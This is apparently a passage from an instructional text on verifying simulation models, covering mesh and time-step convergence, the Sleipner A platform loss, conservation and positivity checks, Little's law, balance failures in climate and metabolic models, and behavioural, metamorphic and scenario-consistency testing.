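Suppose the three results are 0.900, 0.960 and 0.975, and the step halves each time, so r = 2. The differences are −0.060 and −0.015, their ratio is 4, and p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. Each halving therefore cuts the error to a quarter. The formula f1 + (f1 − f2)/(r^p − 1) extrapolates to a step size of zero and gives 0.975 + 0.015/3 = 0.980. The finest run is then off by about 0.005, or half a percent.

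Comparing the observed order with the solver's theoretical order (1 for Euler's method) also tests the code. If a second-order solver shows an observed order of 1, the cause may be a programming error or a sudden change in the model, such as a school closing, that falls in the middle of a step.

The solver's order also affects how much error an acceptance criterion allows. The hospital team required that halving the time step change the peak by less than 1%. With a first-order solver, the error remaining in the finer run is about as large as that change, and with a second-order solver it is about a third as large.

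The formula is valid only if all three runs are fine enough for the error to shrink regularly. If the results jump up and then down, the ratio is negative and has no logarithm. Very large steps can also make a solver unstable. In the hospital program with the discharge rate of 10 per day, Euler's method with a one-day step multiplies the number of patients by 1 − 10 = −9 every day. That instability would have made the mistake obvious, whereas an accurate solver gives a believable 9 beds.

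Discrete-event models jump from event to event, so they have no time step to refine. Their numerical error comes mostly from too few runs, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a gas platform for the North Sea, sank in a Norwegian fjord while its builders were lowering it into the water for a test. Everyone on board escaped. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million. Two of them had studied the failure for the firm responsible for the structural design.

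The base consisted of 24 large concrete cells. The small triangular spaces between them, called tricells, filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand the water pressure. The designers calculated the forces with finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks and solves approximate equations for them. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the platform's operator, Statoil, found that the analysis used 23,000 elements and that the calculated shear forces were only 53% of the correct values where the structure failed. Shear forces tend to slide one part of the wall past the next. The error is usually given as 47%, though later accounts also give 43% and 45%.

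Besides the faulty analysis, the designers used a method that greatly overestimated the strength of the walls. By the design code they used, the wall should have failed under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. The design software was supposed to pick out critical places for engineers to check by hand, but it missed the ends of these walls because the calculated load was too low and the calculated strength too high. Statoil also criticised the arrangement of the steel reinforcement and concluded that the design would still have been wrong with the correct forces.

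NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) reworks the calculation on a simplified tricell. The shear force at the end of the wall can be calculated by hand, because by symmetry each end carries half the load. For a 5-metre wall under a pressure of one newton per square metre, that is 2.5 newtons per metre of height. The finite-element program gives exactly this value on any mesh if the engineer adds up the forces at the corners of the elements. But on a mesh of distorted elements like those in the original analysis, the shear calculated from the stresses at a point inside an element was about 48% off the correct value at that point, and 62% below the value at the end of the wall.

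A finer mesh would have been of limited help. When NAFEMS calculated the shear from stresses on the finest mesh of undistorted elements, results at the critical section and on either side of it still differed by about 20% of the true value, because in theory the stress at the sharp corner is infinite. A mesh refinement study would still have shown the designers that their shear value had not converged.

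*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) describes how two outside firms raised the mesh's irregular elements with the design team at the time. The team corrected some of them but kept those in the tricells. Their angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees, within the 45 degrees a handbook allowed, and an earlier platform had used similar elements. The team had also filled in the corners of the tricells to shorten the walls, which reduced the elements along each wall from six to four. They thought this would not affect the accuracy.

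Wackers disputes the usual verdict that the designers made a "fundamental error", since they broke no rule and their work passed every review. That is a fair defence of the people involved, but they relied on precedent and judgement to settle a question about numerical accuracy that they could have answered by calculating half the load on a wall. Collins and colleagues note that expensive and very formal quality assurance had missed the errors, and recommend always doing simple hand calculations as well. The engineers designed the replacement platform by hand, and most of it was built before the new computer results arrived.

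## Checking conservation and non-negativity

The hand calculation that would have exposed the error at Sleipner uses the fact that the forces at the two ends of a wall must add up to the load on it. Modellers can run similar checks on a simulation if it tracks something that cannot appear from nowhere or vanish, such as people, water or energy. These checks need no data from the real system, and the program can repeat them at every time step.

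### The balance check

In any period, the amount in a system changes by what enters minus what leaves. If a reservoir holds 5.00 million cubic metres of water in the morning, receives 0.30 million during the day and releases 0.20 million, it must hold 5.10 million the next morning. If the program gives 5.07 million, 0.03 million cubic metres are missing. Either the program has lost water, or the person checking it has left out a flow such as evaporation.

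The difference between the program's total and the expected total is the residual. With Wₙ for the total after step n and Δt for the length of the step, the formula is:

residual = Wₙ − Wₙ₋₁ − (inflow − outflow) × Δt

The hospital model is closed, which means that it has no inflow or outflow. Nobody moves into or out of the town, and the dead stay in the count. In the sum of its five equations, every flow cancels:

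- New infections: −βSI/N + βSI/N = 0
- End of the infectious period: −γI + hγI + (1 − h)γI = 0
- Leaving hospital: −δH + (1 − m)δH + mδH = 0

S + I + H + R + D must therefore equal 100,000 at every step. If the tester leaves out the dead (D), the total falls by about 360 over the epidemic and the check reports a fault that doesn't exist.

The residual is rarely exactly zero, because computers round numbers. In the usual double precision (about 16 significant digits), neighbouring numbers near 100,000 are about 0.000000000015 apart. Even if all the rounding errors went the same way, they would add up to roughly a ten-millionth of a person over 2,000 steps, so a tolerance of one millionth of a person is safe for this model. In single precision the gap is about 0.008 people, and a correct program would soon fail the same test. Solvers that find each step's answer by repeated approximation also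 need a looser tolerance, because they stop once they are close enough.

A tight tolerance finds faults early. Suppose the programmer leaves out the factor (1 − h), so that people who go into hospital also count as having recovered at home. This creates 0.06 extra people on the first day and about 2,400 by the end. A check with a tolerance of 0.1% of the population would miss the fault for about a month of simulated time, while one with a tolerance of a millionth of a person would fail at the first step. The tighter check would also immediately find the fault described earlier, in which the program recalculates new infections between two lines of code. With one-day steps, that program loses 0.00016 people on the first day and almost 190 a day when infections peak.

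Small residuals matter more if they always have the same sign, because they add up. Many programs therefore report the total error as well as the error per step. *calc water energy balance errors* (Cherkauer, 1998), a routine for a hydrology model, reports the largest error in any one step and the cumulative error at the end of the run. Percentage errors can mislead early in a run. Flood Modeller's manual page *Stopping Runs that Exceed a Pre-defined % Mass Balance Error* (2022) shows how to stop a flood simulation when the error exceeds 5%, but only after the first half hour. Before that, little water has entered, and a trivial error can be a large percentage of it.

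A residual for the whole model shows that something is wrong but not where. *Mass balance*, in Deltares' manual for a hydrology program, describes separate residuals for water on the land and water moving along rivers. With a residual for each part, the team knows which code to read first.

The team also has to decide what to do when a run fails. In the support thread *model aborted due to "column cbalance error"*, a user's climate simulation had stopped because the carbon in one place did not balance. The adviser could not explain some small negative values and recommended raising the thresholds slightly, after which the run continued. The adviser expected no effect on the simulated climate, and may well have been right. But anyone who loosens a tolerance this way should record it as an unexplained fault, because the next failure may have the same cause and be larger. *Precision guidelines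 for ngen code validation*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, proposes written standards for telling coding errors from unavoidable differences, such as those caused by changing hardware.

### How a stock falls below zero

A hospital cannot have −20 patients. To keep a stock from going negative, the equations must make its net flow zero or positive whenever the stock is zero and no other stock is negative. Nurkhametova, Gomillion and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Patankar predictor-corrector approach for positivity-preserving time integration* why this is enough. A stock that starts at or above zero would have to pass through zero to become negative, and at zero its net flow cannot reduce it.

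A reviewer can test the condition on paper by setting each stock to zero in turn. In the hospital model, δH patients leave hospital each day, so nobody leaves when H is zero. The outflows from S and I also fall to zero when those stocks are empty, and R and D have no outflow, so the equations pass the test. They would fail if the hospital discharged a fixed 20 patients a day, however many it had. The bathtub model in Alexander's trial has this fault.

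Sound equations can still give negative results if the time step is too long. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients, no new admissions and a discharge rate of 0.6 per day, and the program uses Euler's method with a two-day step. The program calculates 0.6 × 100 = 60 discharges a day and uses that figure for both days, so it subtracts 120 patients and gets a stock of −20. The correct number is 100 × e^(−1.2), or about 30, because discharges slow down as the hospital empties.

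The balance check does not detect this error. The program adds the 120 people to the recovered and the dead, so the total is still 100,000. Euler's method and the other common solvers keep such totals constant at any step size, so the team has to test separately for negative values.

Negative stocks can also cause errors in the rest of the model. If an error sets the number of infectious people (I) to −1 while almost everyone is susceptible (S), the infection term becomes negative. The model then moves people from I to S, and I falls faster as S grows, reaching about −7 after ten days. Nurkhametova and colleagues cite earlier work on a simple chemical reaction in which negative starting concentrations drove the solution to infinity in finite time, although the solution is well behaved from any non-negative start.

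### Why setting the stock to zero is not a repair

Replacing any negative value with zero, which programmers call clamping or clipping, can break conservation. In the example above, it changes −20 to 0, but the program has already added 120 people to the recovered and the dead. The town now has 100,020 inhabitants, 20 more than it started with.

This happened on a much larger scale in the atmosphere part of E3SM, a climate model from the US Department of Energy. Every 30 minutes the program calculated how fast processes such as rain were removing water from the air, and then applied those rates over several shorter steps. By the later steps there was sometimes less water left than those rates would remove, so the amount became negative. The program reset negative amounts to zero, which created water.

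In *Impact of numerical choices on water conservation in the E3SM Atmosphere Model*, Zhang, Rasch and colleagues (2018) calculated the residual separately for each process to find the sources of the error. In an early development version, the spurious water would have raised sea level by 12.8 cm per century if it had all rained out and spread evenly over the globe. The estimated real rise in the 20th century was 17–20 cm. The largest source was clipping, and the second largest was a formula for the moisture entering the air from the surface that wrongly treated evaporating ice like evaporating water. When the team corrected both, the figure fell to 0.127 cm per century.

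The error had been easy to overlook because the created water was only 0.06% of global precipitation in the previous generation of the model, but over a century it would have amounted to 7 cm of sea level. Zhang and colleagues used sea level only to express the size of the error and did not measure its effect on the simulated ocean. They also found that the corrections changed the long-term averages of the main atmospheric features very little. The error therefore mattered for studies of the water budget over a century, but much less for studies of average winds.

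### Comparing the remedies

The table shows what each remedy does to the hospital with 100 patients over two days. The correct answer is 30.1 patients.

| Method | Patients after two days | People in all stocks |
|---|---|---|
| One two-day step, no remedy | −20 | 100,000 |
| Set negative stock to zero | 0 | 100,020 |
| Limit the outflow | 0 | 100,000 |
| Positivity-preserving solver (modified Patankar–Euler) | 45.5 | 100,000 |
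| Euler's method, quarter-day steps | 27.2 | 100,000 |
| Euler's method, tenth-of-a-day steps | 29.0 | 100,000 |

Smaller steps are usually the best choice, because they also make the answer more accurate. With Euler's method, this stock stays non-negative if the discharge rate times the step is at most 1, so the step here can be at most 1.67 days. Meeting that limit does not guarantee accuracy, since one-day steps give 16 patients instead of 30. In E3SM, halving all the time steps reduced the main clipping error by a factor of about five.

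Limiting the outflow prevents more from leaving a stock than it contains. Stella, a widely used program for stock-and-flow models, does this automatically for any stock marked non-negative. According to *Flow prioritization*, by Stella's maker, isee systems, the program uses the smaller of two numbers: the outflow in the modeller's equation, and the inflow plus the stock divided by the time step. In the example these are 60 and 50 patients a day, so 100 patients leave over the two days. The total is correct because the receiving stocks also get the reduced flow.

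If a stock has several outflows, Stella fills them in order of priority and sets much of that order automatically, which can distort the results. The hospital has 100 patients and two outflows, recoveries at 51 a day and deaths at 9 a day, but only 50 people a day can leave. All 100 patients recover if recoveries come first, but 18 die if deaths come first. The correct number is 15, because the death rate is 15%.

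isee systems' *Default Options* warns that automatic limits "can also mask errors in formulations" that are supposed to keep stocks positive. With the limits on, a model with a fixed discharge of 20 patients a day would run without any sign of error, even when fewer than 20 patients remain. It therefore makes sense to test a model at least once with the limits switched off. Some quantities, such as a bank balance with an overdraft, may legitimately be negative and should have no such limit.

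Positivity-preserving solvers change the calculation so that stocks cannot become negative. The modified Patankar–Euler method multiplies each outflow by the ratio of the stock's new value to its old value, so the outflow shrinks as the stock empties. In the example, the new number of patients H must satisfy H = 100 − 120 × H/100, which gives 45.5. The receiving stocks get the same reduced flow. In *Modified Patankar Linear Multistep methods for production-destruction systems*, Izzo, Pezzella and colleagues (2024) prove that a family of such methods keeps stocks positive and totals constant with any step size. They also show that the methods can be made as accurate as needed for small steps.

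These solvers are most useful when some processes are far faster than others, as in atmospheric chemistry, where an ordinary solver might need impractically small steps. However, *Issues with Positivity-Preserving Patankar-type Schemes* (2021) found that some of them oscillate around a steady state, and that many lose accuracy when a stock starts at zero, as the hospital, recovered and dead stocks usually do in an epidemic model.

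Another approach keeps the ordinary solver and corrects its result. Nurkhametova and colleagues set negative values to zero and then rescale the rates of transfer between stocks so that the total is right. This lost little accuracy on several difficult chemical systems. It worked less well with explicit solvers such as Euler's method, and reduced the more accurate ones to Euler's level of accuracy. Other researchers look for the closest set of non-negative stocks with the correct total, which requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. The E3SM team corrected its remaining negative values by taking the missing water from a neighbouring layer of air. Zhang and colleagues call such fixes remedies and say that better time-stepping would address the cause.

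### Balances in other kinds of model

At every moment in a discrete-event model, the number of items that have entered must exactly equal the number that have left plus the number still inside. If 500 parts have entered a simulated factory, and 460 have left as finished parts and 12 as scrap, 28 must still be inside.

Little's law, L = λW, also applies to queues and hospitals, and is the rule behind the earlier check of a hospital's admissions, average stay and patient count. Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, defines L as the average number of customers in the system over time, λ as the arrival rate and W as the average time each customer spends there. If 12 patients arrive a day and stay 5 days on average, they occupy 12 × 5 = 60 beds on average. The law follows from counting patient-days in two ways. Over a long period of T days, the occupied beds add up to L × T patient-days.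 The λ × T patients who arrive stay an average of W days each, so the same total must also equal λ × T × W.

The law is useful because any two of the three numbers determine the third. The textbook chapter *Little's Law* gives the example of a woman who keeps an average of 160 bottles in her wine rack and buys eight a month. She has never recorded a date, but the law shows that a bottle stays in the rack for 20 months on average.

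Little's law applies to long-run averages, so checking it can raise false alarms in short runs. Suppose the hospital opens empty, 12 patients arrive a day and each stays exactly five days. The number of patients rises to 60 over the first five days and then stays there. The average is 45 over the first ten days and 58.5 over 100 days, while λW is 60. In the factory models that Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tested, this effect caused most of the false alarms from their behavioural checks, in a task where a large queue remained at the end of a short run.

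Little's law holds exactly over a short period if the modeller counts only the time that customers spend inside that period, as *Mean Flowtime and Inventory in Production Systems* (2004) shows for factories. In the ten-day example, patients spend an average of 3.75 days in hospital before the period ends, and 12 × 3.75 = 45. If the modeller has only the full lengths of stay, *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* recommends calculating confidence intervals instead of expecting the two sides of the equation to match exactly.

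Little's law also fails during a growing epidemic. In the early phase of the hospital model, when infections grow at 0.2 per day, the number in hospital is about 3.3 times the daily admissions, because most of the patients have only just arrived. With an average stay of ten days, Little's law would give 10 times. The change in the hospital stock still equals admissions minus departures exactly.

Physical models have to balance energy. The heat a radiator supplies to a room must equal the heat that escapes plus the increase in stored heat. The land component of CESM, the Community Earth System Model, checks the balance at the ground, where net radiation minus the heat that passes into the air directly or through evaporation, minus the change in stored energy, should be zero. For a machine, the power going in must equal the power coming out plus losses and any change in stored energy. The comparison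 with data, below, includes a motor model that violated this rule by creating energy.

A simulation that breaks physical laws can still look natural. *WorldSolver* (2026) describes a simulation of colliding billiard balls written by the language model GPT-5.6-Sol. The simulation scored 99.5 for appearance but only 73.7 on physical checks of whether the balls overlapped, momentum balanced and the centre of mass moved correctly. Similar checks are possible for models of how materials deform, and *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) assigns them to a second AI agent.

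Economists call this principle stock-flow consistency when it is applied to money. Every payment leaves one account and enters another, and every debt is somebody else's asset. In an economy without foreign trade, if the government spends 100 and collects 80 in taxes, households and firms must end the period with 20 more in money or government bonds. If they gain only 15 in the model, 5 is unaccounted for.

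### How often biochemical models fail

Such faults are easy to survey in models of the chemistry inside cells, because researchers publish these models in standard formats and software can test hundreds at once. In each reaction in a network, the mass of the substances used up must equal the mass of the substances produced. A program can check this without knowing any of the masses by looking for a set of positive masses, one for each substance, that balances every reaction. If there is none, the network is stoichiometrically inconsistent.

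*Integration of metabolic databases for the reconstruction of genome-scale metabolic networks* gives a small example of a model that violates conservation of mass. One reaction turns A into B, and another turns A into B and C. The first reaction requires A and B to have the same mass, which leaves no mass for C in the second. A model with both reactions can make C from nothing by turning A into B and C, then turning B back into A.

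Shin and Hellerstein (2020), in *Isolating structural errors in reaction networks in systems biology*, tested 826 models from BioModels, a public collection whose curators check the entries. They found that 158 (19%) were inconsistent. Their tool, SBMLLint, identifies a small group of reactions that together cause the contradiction. One model with 827 reactions, for example, implied that a substance was heavier than itself.

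The failure rate is higher among genome-scale models, which try to include all the metabolic reactions of an organism. Lieven, Beber and colleagues (2020), in *MEMOTE for standardized genome-scale metabolic model testing*, applied a set of standard tests to 10,780 models. About 70% of the published models built by hand had at least one unbalanced substance, although most of those in one well-maintained collection were consistent, as were models from modern automated pipelines. In a smaller test, reported in *PSAMM*, only 18 of 57 genome-scale models passed. One of the models contained two versions of a reaction that differed only by two hydrogen ions, so running one forwards and the other backwards could produce unlimited hydrogen ions.

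A single bad substance among thousands may not affect the result a researcher cares about, but it can also ruin it, because these models often calculate the maximum growth a cell can achieve, and the calculation will use any free source of material. Lieven and colleagues warn that such errors can let a model produce ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, from nothing. Some later models still fail the consistency test. *Systematic diet composition swap in a mouse genome-scale metabolic model* reports that its new mouse model failed, as had Recon3D, a model of human metabolism. But a large model can pass. *RBC-GEM* reports that its model of the human red blood cell is fully consistent.

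The test for consistency also misses some errors. The reaction ATP → ADP loses a phosphate group, but on its own it passes, because the test doesn't use actual masses and can assign both substances the same mass. Counting atoms would find the error. But Shin and Hellerstein point out that many modellers deliberately leave out water or phosphate because the cell has plenty of both. An atom count then reports faults that the modeller considers harmless.

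### Leaks in climate models

*A Mass and Energy Conservation Analysis of Drift in the CMIP6 Ensemble* (Irving, Hobbs and colleagues, 2021) examined the models in CMIP6, a coordinated set of simulations from climate centres around the world. The study used runs with pre-industrial conditions, in which no outside influence pushes the climate to warm or cool. Nearly all the energy a model gains at the top of the atmosphere should end up in its ocean.

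In ACCESS-CM2, chosen as a typical model, 0.37 watts per square metre entered at the top of the atmosphere but the ocean gained only 0.18, so about half the energy was missing. In several models, the leak was larger than the energy the real planet is currently gaining, an estimated 0.4 to 1.0 watts per square metre. Water conservation was worse, and none of the models closed its atmospheric water budget. In ACCESS-CM2, the figures for evaporation and rain implied that the air lost 1.5% of its water vapour every year, although the vapour in the model hardly changed.

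The models are still useful for studying warming because these leaks are nearly constant over time and about the same in every experiment with a given model. Researchers can subtract the drift in the pre-industrial run from the other runs, and the energy budget then approximately balances for most models, but the subtraction doesn't help with atmospheric water.

Some of the apparent leaks are errors in the published data. Irving and colleagues learned from people who knew ACCESS-CM2 that the published heat flow for its ocean left out several contributions, such as heat from falling snow. The ocean's heat budget balanced once these were included.

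Tang, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating carbon and nitrogen conservation in reported CMIP6 Earth system model data*, found the same problem with carbon on land. They compared the reported flows with the reported changes in storage for 12 models. Five balanced to within 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon. In the others, the mismatch over the historical period was between 115 and 413 billion tonnes, more than the land gained or lost in any of the models. But the net flow of carbon into the land, which is reported separately, agreed well with the change in storage. Tang and colleagues therefore think that the models mostly conserve carbon and that some individual flows are missing from the published data, but the data are not detailed enough to confirm this.

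A balance check is easier to interpret when it runs inside the program, which has access to every flow. Someone who has only the saved output often can't tell whether an imbalance comes from a leak in the model or a flow missing from the output.

### Errors that leave the balance intact

A total can balance because two errors cancel. By checking the ocean separately, Irving and colleagues found that its energy budget was off by −41.5 watts per square metre in climate models from the Japanese group MIROC. The rest of the system was off by +38.0, so the whole was off by only −3.5. Likewise, Tang and colleagues found that total land carbon balanced in a MIROC model although the figures for vegetation and for harvested products did not. The data omitted the flow of harvested carbon from vegetation to products, which cancels out in the total.

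A flow to the wrong compartment also leaves the total unchanged. If the program adds people who die in hospital to the recovered, the town's total is still 100,000, but the death count stays at zero. Checking more specific sums can reveal such errors. In the hospital model, deaths must be 15% of everyone who has left hospital, and everyone who has caught the disease must be in I, H, R or D.

The balance check is meaningless if the program calculates the recovered stock, R, as 100,000 minus the other four stocks, which a programmer may do to save an equation. The total is then always 100,000, and any error in the other stocks ends up in R. The tester should look for this shortcut before relying on the check, and can remove it by calculating R from its own flows.

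Wrong rates also pass these checks, as the mistaken discharge rate of 10 per day did. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found that AI agents that misread a specification can build factory models that conserve every part and obey Little's law, because these models are internally consistent even though they describe a different factory from the one specified.

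## Testing behaviour at extremes and across scenarios

A behavioural test runs a simulation model under conditions where the outcome is already known, at least roughly. Such tests can find faults that leave every balance intact, such as the hospital program's use of the average stay as the discharge rate. If the tester enters a stay of a million days, practically no patient ever leaves, so the number in hospital should climb to about 2,390, which is 3% of everyone infected. The faulty program uses the million as a discharge rate, and its hospital stays empty.

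### Tests from system dynamics

In 1980 Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, and Peter Senge described 17 tests for building confidence in a model. The table applies five of them to the hospital model.

| Test | What the tester changes | What should follow | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme condition | Contact rate β set to zero | No new infections; the 10 people already infectious produce 0.3 admissions on average | A flow that ignores the stock or rate it depends on |
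| Behaviour sensitivity | Average stay raised from 10 to 15 days | The peak rises from 700 to about 900, less than in proportion | A missing mechanism, or parameters tuned to hide one |
| Modified behaviour | Half the town immune at the start, as in a vaccinated town with records | No epidemic, because each case infects at most one other person | A wrong mechanism that happens to fit the usual case |
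| Boundary adequacy | 30,000 people from outside the town added | The recommended number of beds stays about the same | A boundary too narrow for the decision |
| Surprise behaviour | Nothing in particular; any run may qualify | Someone can trace the unexpected result to its cause | An error in the model, or a gap in the tester's understanding |

If those outsiders use the same hospital, the model fails the boundary test, because the peak of about 900 patients exceeds the 780 beds the authority can open.

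Extreme conditions make useful tests because people can predict what should happen under them. Few doctors could say how many beds a town needs when the transmission rate β is 0.4, but anyone can say what happens when it is zero. *Model Validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) makes this point and also describes a version that needs no simulation, in which the reviewer puts extreme values into a single equation and looks at the result.

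The sensitivity test checks whether the real system would react as strongly as the model does. The more common sensitivity analysis measures how much an uncertain input affects the model's answer. High sensitivity isn't a fault in itself, since real epidemics, for example, respond strongly to the contact rate.

Surprising results are the hardest to judge because, as Mass (1981) warns in *Diagnosing Surprise Model Behavior*, it is often difficult to tell whether they reveal an error or an insight. In both of the surprising cases described below, the model was right.

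### Three wrong models that fit the data

A model can match the data and still have a faulty structure, as Barlas showed in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* (1989). Barlas simulated an imaginary epidemic and treated the simulation as the real system. In this system immunity wears off, so the number of sick people rises and falls about every 32 months, and the population grows, so the waves follow a rising trend. Barlas then built three deliberately faulty models of the system. The output of all three matched the "real" data well enough to pass the usual comparisons. The first matched about as well as the system matched itself when Barlas reran it with different random numbers.

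Each model then went through three tests. The extreme condition was an average recovery time of a million months, which means that nobody recovers.

| Fault in the model | Nobody recovers | Sensitivity | Modified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant inflow of people replaces births | Fails | Passes | Small difference |
| Immunity is permanent; other parameters are tuned to produce waves | Fails | Fails | Fails |
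| Many small simplifications | Fails | Fails | Passes with minor problems |

The second model has the most serious fault. It omits loss of immunity, the mechanism behind the real waves, so Barlas raised population growth until the supply of new susceptible people produced similar ones. When he halved the fertility rate, the trend in the real system became flatter and the waves stayed much the same, but in the model the time between waves grew from 35 months to 60. With no population growth, the real system kept oscillating, while the model produced a single outbreak.

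The results also help locate errors. If a model reacts too strongly to fertility, it probably uses births to calculate something that births do not cause.

Barlas could run the "real" system under any condition, which ordinary testers cannot do. When nobody recovered, the number of sick people in that system rose sharply and then slowly declined, because visibly ill people in this imaginary population have no children. In the first model, the number rose and then kept growing. A tester who had not thought about births might have expected that growth and passed the model. The experiment therefore shows that these tests can expose hidden faults if the tester's expectation is correct, but it does not show how often testers' expectations will be correct.

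### Structure before fit

Barlas recommends three stages in a fixed order. The team first compares the equations with what it knows about the system. It then runs the model in structure-oriented behaviour tests, which are used to judge the model's structure and include the first four tests in the table of hospital tests. The team measures how well the output matches the real data only after completing both stages. *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics*, which Barlas published in 1996, has the same three stages.

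The reason for the order is that a system dynamics model is a theory about causes. People use it to predict what would happen if they changed the system, and those predictions are reliable only if the causes in the model resemble the real ones. The second epidemic model would have forecast the next wave quite well. But a health authority using it would have concluded that a lower birth rate spaces out epidemics, and that a vaccine with lasting protection would change little, because in the model infection already gives lasting protection.

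A team that starts by checking how well the model fits the data is likely to fix a bad match by adjusting parameters, and enough adjusting can make a model with the wrong structure fit. In Barlas's order, the team revisits the structure if the model fails in either of the first two stages, and adjusts parameters only in the last stage, when it already has reason to trust the equations.

Barlas and Kanar (2000), in *Structure-oriented Behavior Tests in Model Validation*, limit the argument to models meant to explain something. A purely statistical forecast of next week's admissions isn't meant to explain causes, so only its accuracy matters. Even for causal models, the order is a matter of emphasis. A poor match can reveal a structural fault that nobody thought to test for, as it did in the factory model of Reider and colleagues.

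### Turning expectations into automatic tests

Modellers test few of the many things they know must be true of a model. Peterson and Eberlein (1994), in *Reality check*, found that tests of robustness were usually underused and underdocumented. One reason, according to the manual for Vensim, a widely used system dynamics program, is that such tests take a lot of work by hand, since the modeller has to cut out parts of the model, feed them different inputs and look through the results. Teams often don't repeat the tests after revising the model.

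Peterson and Eberlein's Reality Check, a feature of Vensim, lets the modeller write statements of the form "if this happens, then that must happen". One example in the Vensim manual requires production to be zero whenever capital is zero. The program forces capital to zero, even if the model would never reach zero on its own, and reports a failure if production continues. The statements are separate from the model's equations, so the team can rerun them all after every revision.

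For the hospital, a useful statement would be that there are no admissions when nobody is infectious. Forcing I to zero removes the infectious people from the town, so the balance check has to be off during this test.

Many consequences take time, so the modeller can allow a delay before the check. In another of Vensim's examples, production stops and the program checks half a time unit later that sales have fallen to at most one ten-thousandth of their earlier level. Requiring exactly zero would cause false alarms, because a stock that drains in proportion to its size never empties completely. A statement can also have no condition, for example that debt never exceeds four million. Vensim checks such a statement during every other test, but does not search for circumstances in which it would fail.

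Checking a model against even trivial statements can reveal faults. A Vensim tutorial lists some such statements about a small business, including that a firm without inventory cannot ship anything. The simple model the tutorial then develops fails this check in Vensim because nothing limits shipments to the goods in stock. The reader has to add the link between inventory and shipments.

Barlas and Kanar objected that Reality Check compared numbers, whereas a modeller often expects a pattern, such as growth followed by decline. They trained a program to recognise six classes of curve, so that the tester could specify a condition and an expected shape and the software would do the comparison. Vensim's manual now describes a partial solution, a keyword that requires a variable to start above its old level and later fall and stay below it.

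Modellers who write in a general programming language can use ordinary testing tools instead. Houghton's *Formal Behavior Testing* shows how to do this for system dynamics models in Python. In property-based testing, the tester states a property that must hold for every permitted input, and the software automatically generates hundreds of random inputs to check it. When an input fails, most tools look for a simpler one that also fails, which makes the cause easier to find.

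A good property to test in the hospital model is that the peak number of patients never exceeds the peak daily admissions times the average stay. In the standard run, admissions peak at 92 a day and the average stay is 10 days, so the limit is 920 patients, and the model's peak of 700 is below it. The software could test this property over the whole range of conditions in the acceptance criteria. A single test at the standard values would miss a fault that appears only with long stays.

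### Comparing runs when nobody knows the answer

For most inputs, nobody knows the correct output to check the model against. Metamorphic testing compares two runs instead. The tester runs the model, changes the input in a chosen way, runs it again and checks whether the two outputs have the required relation, called a metamorphic relation.

Doubling both the town's population and its initial number of infectious people must double every stock in the hospital model. This test fails if a programmer has typed 100,000 into the infection term instead of N, because the disease then spreads too fast in the larger town. Doubling h must exactly double the number of patients at every moment. A longer average stay must raise the peak number of patients. In the program with the stay entered in the wrong field, a change from 10 to 15 days lowers the peak from 9 patients to 6, which a tester can see is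 wrong without knowing the right number of beds.

In *On Effective Testing of Health Care Simulation Software*, Murphy, Raunak and colleagues (2011) measured how many faults such relations catch. They made small changes to the code of two simulators, such as replacing a plus with a minus. They left out altered versions that crashed, gave obvious nonsense or produced the same output as the original.

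Metamorphic tests caught all 25 usable faults in a simulator that follows patients through an emergency department. Most of the faults shortened a range of possible durations by one unit, for example from A–B to A–(B−1). No single run can reveal such a fault, because every duration it produces is still allowed. The researchers multiplied the limits of the range by ten and expected the average total time to be ten times as long. In the faulty program the missing unit remains one unit, so the average doesn't grow exactly tenfold. They ran each version 100 times and used a statistical test to distinguish such differences from chance.

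The other simulator models a diabetic patient and the algorithm that controls the patient's insulin. The relations here were looser, for example that a patient of 160 kg should need more insulin in total than one of 60 kg. According to the detailed results, they caught 391 of 724 faults (54%), although the paper's summary gives 60%. They caught 68% of the faults in the simulated patient but only 25% of those in the control algorithm. The algorithm consists of ten rules for different blood sugar levels. A fault in a rule that rarely applies hardly changes the total insulin, so it will seldom change which of two patients needs more.

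The difference between the two simulators comes more from the relations than from the programs. An exact relation such as "ten times as long" exposes small errors, while a directional one such as "more than before" exposes only errors large enough to reverse the result. The 100% figure is also based on 25 faults, most of them of one kind.

Murphy and colleagues used the method to find coding errors. Raunak and Olsen (2021) argue that it also works for validation. If the relation comes from knowledge of the real system, such as heavier patients needing more insulin, a failure may mean the program correctly implements a wrong idea.

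### Scenario consistency

Most simulation studies compare scenarios, such as an epidemic with and without school closures. The results must agree with the known relations between the scenarios. A team can check this scenario consistency with a short checklist.

- Until a policy starts, its run must be identical to the baseline run. If a restriction starts on day 20 and the results differ on day 12, the policy code is changing something too early. The exception is a model in which people react to the announcement.
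- A null policy must have no effect. The tester switches on the restriction with a reduction in contacts of 0% and expects the baseline result. A difference may mean, for example, that the policy code uses its own default value for the length of stay.
- Assumptions that the policy does not affect must be the same in every scenario. If someone updates the hospitalisation fraction from 3% to 3.3% in only one input file, the peak in that scenario rises from 700 to 770, and the increase looks like an effect of the policy.
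- Scenarios with random events should use common random numbers, which means that the same random draws decide the same events in each run.
- The effects must have the expected direction and order. A permanent 50% cut in contacts should prevent more infections than a permanent 25% cut.

Common random numbers also save computing time. Suppose the peak varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 40 beds. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 57 beds, which could easily hide a policy effect of 30. If shared random draws give the paired runs a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to about 18, and the team needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. This requires a separate sequence of random numbers for each process, such as infection or length of stay. With a single sequence, one prevented infection shifts every later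 draw, so the two runs no longer use the same numbers for the same events.

Experts often have to supply the expected direction and order. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2016) note in *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models* that experts often know which way an output should move, and frequently its approximate size, even for systems without data.

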